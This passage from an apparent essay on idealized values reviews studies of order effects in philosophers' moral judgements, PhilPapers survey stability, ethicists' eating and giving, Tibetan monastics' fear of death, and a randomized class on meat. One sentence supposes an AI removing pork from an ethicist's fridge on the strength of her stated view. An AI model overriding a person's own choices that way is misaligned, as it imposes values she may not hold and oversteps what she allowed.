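Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that philosophers were about as easily swayed as other academics. Their figures for the boxcar cases are less clear than that. When Push or Drop came first instead of Switch, the share of equal ratings rose from 26% to 56% among 99 ethics specialists, but only from 42% to 52% among the other 376 philosophers. If the two orders were about equally common in each group, the average shift among philosophers was:

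(99 × 30 + 376 × 10) ÷ 475 = 14 percentage points

The shift across all participants was about 22 points, which implies a shift of about 27 points among academics in other fields. The difference between philosophers and these academics was not quite statistically significant in the researchers' test (*p* = 0.08), so philosophers may have been somewhat steadier in 2015. But they were no steadier in 2012, and the ethics specialists, who had presumably thought most about such cases, shifted by 30 points, about as much as people from other departments. That 30-point figure could be wrong by about 18 points in either direction.

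Philosophers were no less prone than other people to framing effects, which are changes in judgement caused by how the same facts are described. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. A similar pair of versions concerns a nuclear accident.

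| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Academics in other fields | 43% | 83% |

These figures are for whichever case people read first. David Mandel has argued that such answers could be rational, because "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. But philosophers who know these puzzles should realise that the numbers are exact. And if people were reading the words Mandel's way, the wording should have affected answers to the second case as much as the first, but answers to the second case were closer to an even split.

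### When the order of cases reaches a principle

After the cases, participants in both studies were asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. In Push, the man's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty.

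*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that, in the first study, 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap was larger when the order of the moral-luck cases encouraged the same kind of answer. The doctrine was endorsed by 70% of philosophers when both pairs were ordered to make people see a difference between the cases, and by 28% when both were ordered to make people see none. Among ethicists with a PhD, the figures were 62% and 29%.

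By then, everyone had read the same cases, so Horne and Livengood's point about learning from the first case does not apply. The order of the cases did not similarly affect whether non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't see the connection between the principle and the cases.

This result matters more for idealized values than the shifting judgements about boxcars do, because people apply principles to other questions. Suppose Priya, a philosopher, reads Push first, condemns both acts and decides that the difference between means and side effects is unimportant. She may later apply this view to a doctor who gives a dying patient enough painkiller to risk shortening his life. She would then lack the reason that the doctrine of double effect gives for distinguishing this from a lethal injection. If she had read Switch first, she might have kept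 the doctrine.

Idealized values are supposed to be more consistent than present ones. But if someone forms a judgement because of the order in which she read two stories, and then makes her principles consistent with it, the order has influenced her principles too. People who reflect a lot may be especially prone to this, because they notice when a principle and a judgement conflict and feel obliged to change one of them. Their final values would then depend on the path they took, even if they were careful at each step.

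Schwitzgebel calls what the philosophers did rationalisation. Jeremy Pierce replied in a comment on the post that some philosophers think we should derive principles from our judgements about cases, so Priya may be using the right method. But even if the method is right, its results are only as good as the judgements it starts from, and she would not want her view of medicine to depend on the order of the questions in a questionnaire.

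The 2015 study did not replicate the result. Fifty-nine percent of philosophers who read Switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read it second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The margin of error excludes an effect as large as the 16 points found in 2012.

Unlike the first questionnaire, though, the second had no moral-luck cases, placed the disease cases just before the question about the doctrine, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones without knowing about the earlier research. They showed almost no effect, but they were too few to rule out a 16-point effect.

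Another result from 2015 suggests that the cases philosophers see can still influence the principles they endorse. Philosophers who had seen Drop were more likely than those who had seen Push to call harming someone face to face morally better than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). But the effect on the Doctrine of the Double Effect has not been replicated, so Mihailov's (2023) description of philosophers' endorsement of principles as susceptible to order effects is too strong.

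### Actors, observers and a shark

Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich (2013) tested whether philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They used Switch and a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers will kill a group of captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. The philosophers in the study had PhDs and were attending a conference. Rini reports that in one case, 36% of them approved of the act when they were the actor, compared with 9% when someone else was. In the other case, the figures were 89% and 64%. Non-philosophers approved more often when someone else was the actor.

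This effect may not exist. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of it in either group, although their study was large enough that it would probably have detected one. They also mention another failed replication. In *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) also doubts a follow-up in which the smell of disinfectant seemed to influence philosophers' moral judgements, because studies of that kind have generally not held up.

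In a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five possible biases. In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl could divert it by making a noise, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Half the participants judged the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The other half judged a version that ended by mentioning the fisherman's death instead.

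The wording significantly affected laypeople but not moral philosophers. However, a version of the disease problem did significantly affect philosophers. Under a more lenient test, philosophers also showed two of the other biases, and laypeople showed four in all. The combined effect was smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, and that nobody can predict which ones without testing them. There is little evidence for the advantage. In the discussion below the article, one of them agreed that the shark result would no longer be significant if they corrected for having tested five effects, though he expected it to replicate. Still, a partial advantage is plausible. Someone who has taught problems like the shark problem for years knows that "five people saved" and "one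 person killed" describe the same outcome. The equivalence is harder to see in the disease problem because the reader has to subtract.

Horvath's survey of the field covers one more result in the philosophers' favour. Löhr (2019) found that philosophers were somewhat more consistent in their answers to different versions of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Overall, though, Horvath calls philosophers' special expertise in judging cases largely a myth. He contrasts it with chess, where an average club player has a 0.6% chance of beating an international master. Chess players get fast, reliable feedback on thousands of positions. Ethicists don't get that kind of feedback, and neither does anyone else who spends ten years thinking about what she owes her parents.

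### Whether philosophers were giving their considered views

Rini thinks the early studies misunderstood what philosophers were doing. A philosopher who has taught the boxcar cases for many years would naturally answer a survey about them by repeating her usual answer. A non-philosopher has to work out an answer on the spot, which is a different task. The order of the cases should not alter the philosopher's memory of her own view, even if that view was biased from the start. If order did affect philosophers, something must have stopped them from reporting what they already thought.

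The order effect is hard to explain by saying that some of the philosophers were not really experts or were too distracted to recognise the cases. The researchers found most of them through university departments, and 94% of those in the second study had PhDs. Participants also spent more than half a minute on a short case, and those who had to reflect took much longer without showing a smaller order effect.

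A better explanation is that many philosophers had never settled on an answer. In an earlier survey that allowed a range of replies, only 47.9% simply accepted or rejected switching the trolley. The rest gave replies such as leaning towards one side or saying there was no fact of the matter. A philosopher who has no view but must choose may well be swayed by whatever she has just read. Rini argues that such choices are poor evidence of considered judgements, the confident and stable ones that the philosopher John Rawls thought moral theories should rely on.

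In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 40% of philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion on the boxcar cases and the doctrine, and 20% claimed expertise on them. Order effects were no smaller in these groups and, if anything, were slightly larger. This favours the last of Rini's explanations, that some philosophers' views are unstable without their realising it.

But the comparison was not very sensitive. Based on the researchers' figures, even the best of these subgroup tests could reliably detect a difference only if one group shifted by about 27 points and the other hardly at all. If holding a stable opinion halved the order effect, the study would probably have missed it. Rini also replied that few professionals would tell a researcher their opinions were unstable if the researcher hadn't explained that there was nothing wrong with that.

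Asking philosophers better questions might give a different result. Jennifer Cole Wright found that the order of the cases affected non-philosophers' judgements less when they were confident in them. Confidence in a particular judgement may predict its stability better than a general claim to have stable opinions. Rini recommends asking philosophers how confident they are, letting them say that they have no settled view, and questioning the same people again later.

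Rini also argues that the manipulations affected only a minority. She takes the gap between 70% and 28% endorsement to suggest that order influenced 42% of philosophers. But 42% is a minimum, because the gap would be the same if order moved 50% of them one way and 8% the other.

### Survey answers and published arguments

A philosopher's article is also more considered than her survey answers. She may work on it for a year, present it to critics and drop an example that no longer convinces her. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that the order of the cases would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson or John Martin Fischer, who wrote influential work on them. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, they also found no strong link between the order in which a paper presents the cases and the conclusions it reaches.

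This is the best evidence that careful work removes order effects, but it is weak because a philosopher writing a paper knows her conclusion before she chooses the order of her examples. A better test would use the order in which she first came across the cases, perhaps as a student, but nobody recorded it.

Mike Otsuka has suggested that the order in which philosophers encountered cases may have influenced the whole field. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Most moral philosophers think diverting it is permissible, even though this uses his death as a means. Otsuka notes that they first met this case in discussions of the ordinary trolley problem, where diverting the trolley already seemed acceptable.

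Before a class of undergraduates had heard of the ordinary trolley problem, he described to them a case like Push and then a looping case of his own. Most of those who gave an opinion said killing the one person was impermissible in both cases. In a separate online test, people who were given a looping case first were evenly divided.

A show of hands in one lecture is weak evidence, and the philosophers may have good reasons that the students lacked. But if Otsuka is right, decades of published argument can preserve an order effect instead of correcting it, because each new paper starts from the agreed judgement about Loop. Researchers could test this by teaching the cases in different orders to students who have never heard of them, then asking for their views after a term of reading both sides.

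### Boxcars and ordinary moral questions

Some critics think trolley problems are too artificial to reveal anything about ethics. In his early work, Rawls wanted considered judgements to concern fairly easy cases that come up in ordinary life. People don't ordinarily have to decide whether to push a man in front of a boxcar, and anyone who did would worry about whether it would work, but the story stipulates that it will.

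The objection is weaker because order affected more than the boxcar cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects with the drunk driver, and drunk driving is common. The disease problem produced the largest framing effects of all, and governments do choose between health programmes. So unfamiliar technology and certain outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

The artificial cases have a different weakness as a test of idealized values. Much of what people gain from long reflection is knowledge. Members of the French convention, for example, could question doctors. Someone who thinks about Switch for ten years learns nothing new about the boxcar, because the story already contains every relevant fact. So the cases can test whether reflection makes people's reactions steadier, but not whether it corrects mistakes about the world.

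### Who becomes a philosopher

Even a clear difference between philosophers and other people would not show that studying philosophy caused it. The difference could be a selection effect, meaning that it existed before they studied philosophy. People choose to become philosophers, and universities choose whom to admit and employ.

Suppose there are 1,000 students, and nothing they study will change how easily order sways them. It sways 10% of the 200 "steady" students and 40% of the 800 "changeable" ones. Steady students are more attracted to philosophy, so 20 of them become philosophers, along with 20 of the changeable ones. The share that order sways in each group is then:

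philosophers = (20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4) ÷ 40 = 25%

everyone else = (180 × 0.1 + 780 × 0.4) ÷ 960 = 34%

Philosophers would look steadier by 9 percentage points, although training did nothing.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Philosophy may attract people who easily see both sides of a question. Suppose order would have swayed 44% of future philosophers before they began, and training reduced this to 34%. They would look like everyone else, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that training was useless. This possibility matters more here because most of the studies found little or no difference.

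It might also explain why the ethics specialists in 2015 were so easily swayed. People who are drawn to both answers in Switch may find such questions fascinating, and so have more reason to spend a career on them than people who find the answer obvious.

Both of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies compared philosophers with other academics, which removes some differences in general education but not differences in temperament or in who answers the invitation email. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students are good at evaluating arguments. These skills may come from training, but in another study they cite, 40 hours of lectures on logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a well-known reasoning problem. Perhaps people who are already good at such puzzles are more likely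 to study philosophy.

A university with too many applicants for an ethics course could assign places by lottery. Researchers would test all the applicants before the course and again a year after it ended. The winners and losers would have started out alike on average, so a later difference in order effects would probably come from the course. One course provides much less training than a career in philosophy, but the lottery would separate the effects of training from those of selection, which no comparison of professors with the public can do.

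### Equal order effects and longer reflection

The studies are good evidence that a career in moral philosophy does not make people immune to the effects of question order and wording. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect at all, since selection or the small number of specialists could hide a moderate benefit. A researcher who uses ethicists' views as a substitute for idealized values should at least vary the order and wording of the questions, as she would for anyone else.

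Two groups can also show equal order effects without having equally good views. Their average opinions can differ, and one group may have better reasons. The philosophers in the 2015 study, for instance, were less willing than other academics to gamble with people's lives under either wording.

A philosopher can have a long career without reflecting for long on the question a survey asks. An expert on the ethics of punishment may have thought about Switch for only a few hours, mostly as a student. Someone like Nadia, who has worried for months about whether to take in her father, may have reflected far more on that decision than most ethicists have on any case in these studies. Whether months of thought would make her judgement steadier is a separate question from whether a PhD makes people steadier in general.

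In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Aaron Maltais proposed telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this could either reduce the effect or increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent. Researchers could show each philosopher her answers and those of colleagues who had read the cases in the other order, then ask again after a month. If the two groups' answers converged, reflection would have corrected at least the influence of order. If the answers still differed, philosophers who knew about the effect would still hold different views because of which case they had read first.

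## The views and conduct of people who have reflected for years

The order of two survey questions may sway a philosopher's answers, but she may still reach better views than other people over a career. If long reflection works, we might expect people who have done a lot of it to agree more with one another and to act on their conclusions. Researchers have looked for both effects in philosophers. Others have asked whether Tibetan monks who deny that there is a lasting self are less afraid of losing the self.

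### Eleven more years of thinking about ethics

In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers put 30 philosophical questions to 931 philosophers from 99 departments. They repeated those questions in the second PhilPapers Survey in 2020 and added 70 more. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

One repeated question was about the best general theory of ethics. The options were deontology, consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Another question was about moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

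PhilPeople, the website that publishes the results, separates changes in the profession from changes in individuals. One comparison covers similar departments in both years, so it includes the effect of older philosophers retiring and younger ones taking their jobs. Another covers only the people who answered both surveys:

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
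|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |

The remaining philosophers chose several answers, gave some other answer or skipped the question.

The percentages in the last two columns fit a group of 337 people. In 2009, 230 of them chose a single theory of ethics: 77 chose deontology, 99 consequentialism and 54 virtue ethics. The chance that two of these 230 people, picked at random, agreed with each other was about:

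(77² + 99² + 54²) ÷ 230² = 0.35

In 2020 the chance of agreement was 34%. It would be 33% if three theories were equally popular, so in both years the disagreement was almost as great as it could be. On moral realism, the chance of agreement among those who took a side rose from 54% to 56%, compared with 50% for an even split. Although these people had eleven more years to hear one another's arguments, their views barely converged.

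The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers, which lowered support for most single answers, so Bourget and Chalmers adjust the changes to account for this. Among people who took both surveys, consequentialism lost 5.7 points, but the three theories lost 1.7 points on average, so the "swing" against consequentialism was 4.0 points. Most swings were below 2 points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the impression that philosophers don't often change their views.

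That doesn't follow, because swings are net changes, so people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. The totals in the table show that at least 26 of the 337 people changed their answer to the theory question, and the true number could be several times higher. With only two waves, the survey also can't distinguish lasting changes from the passing ones that Kiley and Vaisey found in their panels.

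Even the largest shift among philosophers who took both surveys, 5.9 points towards not diverting the trolley, may have come from a change in the questionnaire. The 2020 survey added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge. About 22% of philosophers who saw that question first refused to divert the trolley, compared with 11% of those who saw it second. (One published table has these columns swapped.) If half of the returning philosophers saw the footbridge question first, refusals would rise by about 6 points even if nobody had reconsidered anything since 2009. Among those who took a side, refusals rose by about that much.

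### Agreement on practical questions

Philosophers agree much more about particular practices. Mark Boespflug surveyed philosophers anonymously in two studies and charts their answers on his page *ethics data*. For the first study, he recruited people through popular philosophy blogs and analysed the answers of 364 who had a graduate degree in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom had some expertise in ethics. Because people who respond to a blog notice may not be representative, he then invited 136 ethicists from randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

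Among people in the first group who gave a definite answer, 91% thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester. Of those with expertise on punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. Of those with expertise on assisted dying or euthanasia, 78% thought physician-assisted dying was morally permissible. In the second group, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and everyone condemned slavery, dangerous child labour and killing people for their religion. The ethicists were evenly divided on only a minority of the roughly 100 issues, including abortion in the third trimester, zoos and cuts to police funding.

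The 2020 PhilPapers Survey supports the same conclusion. Three quarters of the philosophers who answered thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible.

Boespflug's participants were as divided about moral theory as Bourget and Chalmers's were. This is compatible with their agreement about executions, because people can reach the same practical conclusion from different theories. A consequentialist might oppose executions because she thinks they fail to deter murder. A deontologist might think the state has no right to kill a prisoner who no longer threatens anyone, and a virtue ethicist might think executions make a society vengeful. If philosophers reached the verdict independently for these different reasons, their agreement would be better evidence for it than any one of the arguments. It would also make a proposal like Yudkowsky's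 more promising, since people could agree on what to do without first settling which theory is right.

But their views may not be independent. Graduate students in ethics read many of the same articles on abortion and hear objections from supervisors who have read them too. A student who finds the usual conclusions absurd may choose another field. In both of Boespflug's studies, liberal participants outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, so he considers whether their views simply reflect a shared political outlook.

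He replies that people prone to groupthink should also agree about moral theory, and ethicists don't. This is reasonable, but political parties don't take positions on virtue ethics, so there is little pressure to conform about it. He also argues that being conservative did not predict ethicists' views on most of the controversial issues, but his figures show that it did for some of the most contested ones. In the first study, 11% of conservatives thought first-trimester abortion should generally be legal, compared with 91% of all participants. Only 21% of conservatives thought physician-assisted dying permissible. Conservatives in the second study look more liberal, but their percentages are nearly all multiples of 25, which suggests there were only four of them.

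The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood suggests that something about philosophy itself leads philosophers towards liberal views on homosexuality and the death penalty. BMJ's *Concord in Ethics and Bioethics* (2010) offers a different explanation: academics in general are more likely to have the relevant scientific data. If so, philosophers' views on these questions would still deserve some weight, because idealized values are supposed to be well informed, but biologists' views would deserve about as much.

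Bioethicists raise a similar problem. Their views may differ from the public's because they have thought harder about moral questions in medicine and biology, or because they come from different backgrounds. According to *Survey*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, 824 of the 1,713 bioethicists contacted for one study completed it, and 87% of them thought abortion ethically permissible. *Bioethicists Today* reports that bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion but less likely to accept paying organ donors. It also found the field less diverse than the American population, and even than other academic disciplines.

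In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The more obvious explanation is that people who already believe in God are more likely to want to study the arguments for God's existence, though perhaps studying them convinces people. Ethics could have a similar selection effect, since some people may go into it because they already care about animals or prisoners.

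Researchers could learn more by surveying ethicists in countries where most educated people support the death penalty. If these ethicists opposed it nearly as often as American ethicists do, local opinion would be a poor explanation for the agreement, although the two groups might still agree because they had read the same American articles.

### What ethicists say about meat and what they eat

To find out whether ethicists act on their views, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, 58% of the people they had contacted. They asked what the professors thought of various kinds of behaviour and then what they did themselves. Meat divided the groups most:

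| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average number of meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate none at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the groups differed only marginally in whether they reported eating it at their last evening meal. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no issue on which ethicists behaved significantly better than both the other philosophers and the professors outside philosophy.

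For meat, this conclusion is easy to overstate. Ethicists were twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they ate no mammal meat. Their dinners are also about what we should expect if their views did influence them. Among ethicists who thought eating meat was bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The figures for professors outside philosophy were almost the same, at 23% and 51%. If ethicists with a given view behave like other professors with that view, but more of them hold the strict one, the share of ethicists who ate meat should be:

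0.60 × 0.23 + 0.40 × 0.51 = 0.34

The actual figure was 37%. Either way, the expected gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy is only about 10 percentage points, because many people who condemn eating meat still eat it, and many who don't condemn it happened not to eat it at dinner. A study with fewer than 200 people in each group would often miss a gap of that size. The other philosophers fit this account less well, because they ate the least meat at dinner even though they were less likely than ethicists to condemn it.

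Ethicists' stricter views had less visible effect on their giving. Only 9% of them said that the typical professor need not give to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Excluding answers of zero, ethicists thought the typical professor should give 5.9% of income and reported giving 3.7% themselves. Professors outside philosophy recommended 4.8% and reported giving 3.6%. The researchers also promised half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. Ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without this promise.

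Such reports are only partly reliable. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Of 122 professors who received all three and claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all of them. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they knew. Ethicists replied about as often as everyone else. Reports of meat-eating seemed similarly biased, because about a third of the professors who claimed to eat meat at one to three meals a week had eaten it at their last dinner. The bias was about equal in all three groups, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

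Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They reported in *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019) that ethicists and other philosophers expressed more lenient views than other professors on some issues. Vegetarianism was the only issue on which ethicists held stricter views and also reported acting on them. Two studies now suggest that ethicists are more likely to be vegetarian. They may have become vegetarian by studying the arguments, or vegetarians may be more likely to become ethicists. Neither study can distinguish these explanations, because each professor answered only once.

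### Monks who deny the self and fear its end

People can also accept a conclusion without feeling any differently. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that a person's survival over time is only a chain of connected experiences, and wrote that he then found death less bad. Buddhism similarly teaches that there is no lasting self. If Parfit's reaction is typical, people who have studied this teaching closely should be less afraid of death and more willing to give up some of their own future for someone else.

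Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this with Tibetan monastics. Jarrett (2018), in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*, describes them as monks in training living in exile in India. The study compared them with lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Hindus in India, and American Christians and atheists. The monastics denied the continuity of the self especially strongly, as their training would suggest. But they were significantly more afraid of death than any other group, and the least willing to give up a little extra life of their own to extend someone else's.

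The questionnaire divided the fear of death into six parts, including what would happen to one's family and punishment in the hereafter. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports that the monastics scored especially high on the fear of self-annihilation, which their belief should relieve. This difference between the parts makes it less likely that they were just more inclined to give high ratings. The researchers note that people have a very strong sense of being the same person throughout life, as Buddhists themselves have recognised, and suggest that the fear of death may be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to overcome.

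There are other explanations. People who are troubled by death may be more likely to enter a monastery. Monastic life may also make people think about death more often, so the training could produce both the belief and the fear. In the choice about a longer life, a monk who believes a human life is a rare opportunity for spiritual practice might have a religious reason to keep the extra time. The question was also hypothetical, so his answer may not show what he would do.

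The participants were also still in training, so the study cannot rule out that the belief has an effect after thirty years. Researchers could test this by questioning novices when they enter a monastery and following them for decades. Comparing young monks with old ones would be quicker but less reliable, because those who found the teaching least helpful may have left.

### Assigning students to a class on meat

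Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided the problem of selection by randomly choosing who would study an ethical question. In their experiment, published in 2020, they divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article defending vegetarianism, could watch a related video and discussed the subject with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes. The other group did the same for charitable giving.

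In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said they ate. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group contained meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

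That is a large effect for such a short lesson. It is also about the size we would expect if the extra 14% of students who now condemned factory-farmed meat had stopped buying meat altogether:

0.14 × 52 = 7 percentage points

The totals would look the same whether a minority of students changed their habits completely or many more each cut down a little. The first would mean that the lesson convinced that minority. The second could happen without anyone being convinced, perhaps because the video made burgers unappealing to students for a while.

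The purchase records cover weeks rather than years. In later work, the same researchers again found that students bought less meat after such a class. Andrew Jalil and colleagues randomly assigned students to a talk about meat, health and climate change, and found that it still affected their purchases three years later. So a lesson can have a lasting effect on conduct, though this talk was mainly about health and the environment, not the moral status of animals.

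Random assignment shows that the class caused the change, but not that the change came from reflection. The students read an argument for only one side, as did the people who talked to one of Lyu's chatbots. The case for reflection would be stronger if another group had read both that argument and a defence of eating humanely raised meat, and had still bought less meat.

The experiment also lacks the long reflection that made ethicists and monks worth studying. The students discussed the question for about an hour, whereas many ethicists have spent years on it. An experiment that assigned places on a longer ethics course by lottery would narrow that gap a little.

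### Weak will or a view not really held

Suppose Ingrid, who teaches ethics, says that regularly eating pork is bad but has bacon for breakfast. She may sincerely hold the view and fail to live up to it, which philosophers call weakness of will. Or she may have said it because she can't find a flaw in the argument for it, although she doesn't believe the conclusion.

Whether Ingrid is weak-willed or doesn't really hold her stated view matters for idealized values. If she is weak-willed, her stated view is better evidence of what she values than the fact that she eats bacon. Yudkowsky's proposal would then favor her stated view, because she wishes she were someone who could resist bacon. If she doesn't really hold the view, an AI that removed the pork from her fridge would be imposing a conclusion from a seminar on her.

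Some of the apparent gap between professors' views and their conduct in the survey may not be real. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors to judge *regularly* eating meat, so someone who thought it bad could still eat meat occasionally without contradicting that view. Many also condemned it only mildly. On a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), ethicists gave it an average rating of 4.0, just below the neutral midpoint of 5. People do many things they consider slightly bad, such as driving when they could walk. Only twelve professors in the whole survey gave regularly eating meat the worst rating, and none of them had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

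Ethicists were the most likely to condemn eating meat, including many who ate it. This suggests that studying ethics doesn't mainly make people better at finding excuses for what they already do, since ethicists would then be unusually comfortable with eating meat. At least on this question, reflection seems to have made their views stricter without always changing what they ate.

Randy Cohen, who wrote an ethics column for The New York Times, once defended himself by saying that he was hired to write about virtue, just as sports writers can cover baseball without being able to hit a curveball. But *the moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013) quotes him calling this defence a "self-serving rationalization" and saying that thinking about ethics all day had made him painfully aware of his own failings. Someone who didn't really hold a moral view would have little reason to feel bad about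 acting against it. Guilt isn't conclusive evidence that someone holds a view, though, since people can feel guilty about breaking rules they rejected long ago, such as a former believer who skips church.

In a better test, people would choose in advance. Ingrid could privately choose her meals a month before a conference, when she isn't hungry and can't smell the bacon. If she orders vegetarian food and then takes the bacon at the buffet, she is probably weak-willed. If she orders bacon for every morning, temptation is a poor explanation, and she probably holds the view weakly or not at all. Researchers could offer students the same choice before and after a class on meat. If the class changed what they ordered for next month but not what they bought for lunch, it would have changed their views without giving them the willpower to act on those views.

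## What each design can show about idealized values

The studies that assigned people at random gave them at most a few hours of argument, far short of ten years of moral reflection. Every other design also has limitations, and the table lists the strongest claim about people's values that each design can support.

| Design and cases | Time covered | New reasons supplied | Random assignment | Control for noise | Control for outside influence | Strongest claim |
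|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions (Klingefjord, Hobbhahn) | Under an hour | Few or none | No | None | None | People approve of a value or procedure today |
| Repeated choices (Rehren, Boerstler, Keswani) | One to two weeks | None | No | Strong, from repeated questions | Only a quiet interval | Answers vary this much when nobody supplies a reason to change |
| Panels (Kohlberg, Kiley and Vaisey, Colby) | Nearly 3 to about 20 years | Whatever life brings | No | Good with three waves, weak with two | None | Some changes last, and most changed survey answers don't |
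| Diaries and chats (Hofmann, Huhtala and Kunnen, Yun) | 3 days to 16 weeks | Few | No | Partial, from many reports per person | None | People had these doubts and gave these reasons at the time |
| Deliberation (French convention, America in One Room) | 4 days to 4 months, with one follow-up after a year | Many, from several sides | To working groups, in France | Control group in America | Mixed groups and opposing speakers | Informed people reached these conclusions in this company |
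| Chains (Ought) | Up to 41 turns of ten minutes | Whatever each player adds | No | Known right answers | None | Handovers can lose or preserve work, though nobody has shown this for moral questions |
| Persuasive chatbots (Lyu, Teng) | Two to three weeks | One side's | Yes, in Lyu's study | Comparison group or neutral chats | Opposed chatbots, in Lyu's study | An adviser's influence can last two weeks |
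| Philosophers and others (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | Careers, measured once | Years of professional debate | Of the order of cases only | Comparison of the two orders | None | A career in ethics doesn't remove order effects |
| Long-term reflectors (PhilPapers, ethicists' conduct, Tibetan monastics) | Years or decades, measured once or twice | Professional debate or religious teaching | No | None | None | Long reflection is compatible with lasting disagreement |
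| Classes on meat (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer) | Weeks | One side's | Yes | Comparison class | Equal time on another subject | An argument can change what people buy |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps cheaply. For example, asking panel members each question twice within a week, in every wave, would measure both noise and lasting change. Other gaps will remain, since researchers can't randomly assign people to spend thirty years in a monastery.

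Better controls alone do not make a study more informative about idealized values. Even perfectly stable answers in Keswani's kidney study would have shown only what participants thought at the time.

### Five sessions and a hundred

Suppose researchers fix the weaknesses in the table and bring the same people back again and again to discuss one moral claim. Half of them agree with it at first, and agreement rises. The researchers want to know where it would end up, so they fit a curve. Here are two candidates, with *t* counting the sessions from 0:

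levelling off: agreement = 70 − 20 × 0.8^*t* percent

still rising: agreement = 50 + 7.3 × ln(1 + *t*) percent

In the first model, each session closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 70%. In the second, each session adds less than the one before, but the gains never stop.

| *t* | Levelling off | Still rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 60.1% |
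| 4 | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| 12 | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| 30 | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 83.7% |

Over the first five sessions, the curves are never more than about 1.1 points apart. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not distinguish them. Eight more sessions wouldn't help, because the curves nearly meet again at *t* = 12. By *t* = 100 they differ by almost 14 points, with about a third of people still rejecting the claim in one future and about a sixth in the other.

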